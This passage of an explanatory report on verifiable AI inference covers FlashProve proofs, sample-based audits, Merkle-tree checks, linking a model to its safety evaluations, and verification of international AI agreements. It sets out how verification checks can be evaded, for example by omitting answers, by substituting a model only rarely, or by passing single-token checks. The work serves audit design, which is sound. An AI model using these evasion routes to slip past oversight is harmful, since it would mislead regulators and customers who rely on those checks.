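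Earlier systems were far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through Llama 2 13B. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the VerInf system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Maverick. FlashProve would need about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens in a full batch, or about a minute for a single request. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code.

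FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times as much processor time to prove a text as vLLM, a common serving program, needs to process the same text as a prompt. The ratio is smaller when proving is compared with generating a whole answer, because a model generates text more slowly than it processes a prompt. If generation takes three to five times as long, proving takes roughly 14 to 32 times as much processor time as generating the same tokens.

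### What a FlashProve proof covers

The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers, which involve rounding, and often sample their answers. Ticong reports that Anthropic scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. Such a mismatch doesn't show that anyone substituted a model, because even if each token had a 98% chance of matching, independently of the others, a 300-token reply would match throughout only about 0.2% of the time.

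This is a serious practical obstacle because an honest operator couldn't prove its ordinary answers afterwards. It would have to serve customers the whole-number version from the start. FlashProve also offers a looser check that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. Passing it doesn't establish how the operator generated the text, so a substitute model that produces similar text might also pass.

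The test used a 4-bit version of Maverick published by a third party. A valid proof would therefore show that a customer received that compressed version. A customer who had paid for full precision would need a commitment to the full-precision weights.

The main benchmark checked only one token per request. If a substitute's tokens matched the claimed model's top choice 80% of the time, checking one random token would expose only a fifth of the substitute's answers. The researchers also checked every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed, so an auditor has good reason to insist on the full check.

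Infobae lists further limits. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time an operator takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

The researchers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's main security properties. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover the C++ program. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs either. A mistake in that program might reveal something about the weights, but a sound checking program would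 still reject a false proof.

### Proving a random sample

An operator can reduce the cost by proving only some of its answers. Suppose an endpoint gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them (5%) from a substitute, and the operator has to prove 100 of the answers, chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the substitute's answers is about

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$$

The operator must fix all its answers before anyone chooses the sample, for example by publishing a hash of the full list. The choice must then come from a source neither side controls. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, suggest hard-to-guess public values such as lottery results for a similar purpose. The auditor must count a missing proof as a failure, or the operator could decline to prove the substitute's answers.

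An operator could also leave those answers off the list. Customers can detect this by checking that the list includes the answers they received. If they check 1% of all answers at random, they have about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one of 500 omitted answers.

At 1,024 tokens per request, proving 100 of 10,000 answers, or 1%, would take one processor about 16 minutes. Checking the proofs would take about 28 minutes, and they would fill 1.9 GB. Proving all 10,000 answers would take about 26 hours, checking them would take another 47 hours, and the proofs would fill 188 GB. Proving 1% would add 70% to 95% to the processor time for reading prompts, or roughly 14% to 32% to the time for writing answers.

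The sample works much less well if the operator rarely uses the substitute:

| Answers from a substitute (of 10,000) | Chance of catching one, 1% proved | Chance of catching one, 10% proved |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 64% | More than 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

A 1% sample is enough to deter a reseller, which has to replace many answers to save money. But a state could use a substitute model for only one important answer each day. Ruling that out requires proving every answer, because a daily 1% sample would take about 300 days to reach a 95% chance of catching a substitution, and by then the answers might have served their purpose.

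These figures assume that the check exposes every substituted answer in the sample. If each proof covers one token and the check exposes only a fifth of the substituted answers, the chance that 100 proofs catch substitution in 5% of answers falls from 99.4% to 63%.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster check, in which the operator commits to all the intermediate values behind an answer. The operator builds a Merkle tree by hashing each value, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one remains. The operator can later reveal one of about a million values by sending 20 hashes with it. The verifier checks a few randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but a single check can miss a false calculation, so the method suits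 operators who face repeated audits and a penalty if caught cheating.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a way to verify inference in services that already use cryptography to keep customers' questions private. For a single pass through Llama 2 7B, one version was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method then available, though its guarantees are not identical.

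### Connecting a model to its evaluation

A proof of inference shows which weights produced an answer, but a regulator also wants to know that those weights passed a safety evaluation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposes proving that a fixed set of weights produced the reported evaluation results. Customers can then challenge the operator to show that the model serving them has the same weights. The paper demonstrates this on several kinds of model, but the transformers were small.

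Couteau and colleagues reduce the auditor's share of the work. To check a claimed statistic, such as the rate of harmless answers, to within a margin $g$, the model's owner evaluates a number of answers proportional to $1/g^2$ and the auditor rechecks a number proportional to $1/g$. For a margin of one percentage point, those are roughly 10,000 and 100, ignoring constant factors. Their analysis assumes that the owner doesn't change the model during the check. The method can show that a model behaves as claimed, but the auditor needs a commitment and further proofs to know that customers get the same model afterwards.

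### Agreements between states

Plans for verifying international agreements on AI rely mainly on access to hardware and people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, none of which consists of querying an endpoint. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

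Attestation fits the layer that relies on the chips' own security features. Recomputation could use the monitoring devices, because a device that records a data centre's traffic would stop the operator from leaving answers off the list. Inspectors could still use queries as an inexpensive warning between visits.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first reference architecture for checking computing between parties that don't trust each other. It lists the privacy of AI users among the system's most important properties, which matters because a verifier who recomputes answers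 has to see the questions. No one has yet tested the design against attackers in a laboratory.

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Regulators could, for example, confirm that processors are busy answering customers' requests and so can't be training a new model at the same time. This would apply only to processors the regulators know about.

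The same gap limits what proofs can establish about a government's own use of AI. A government could attach a valid proof to every answer from the inspected endpoint and still plan its military operations with a different model on a private network. To find the second model, inspectors would need to locate the chips that run it and account for how the government uses them.
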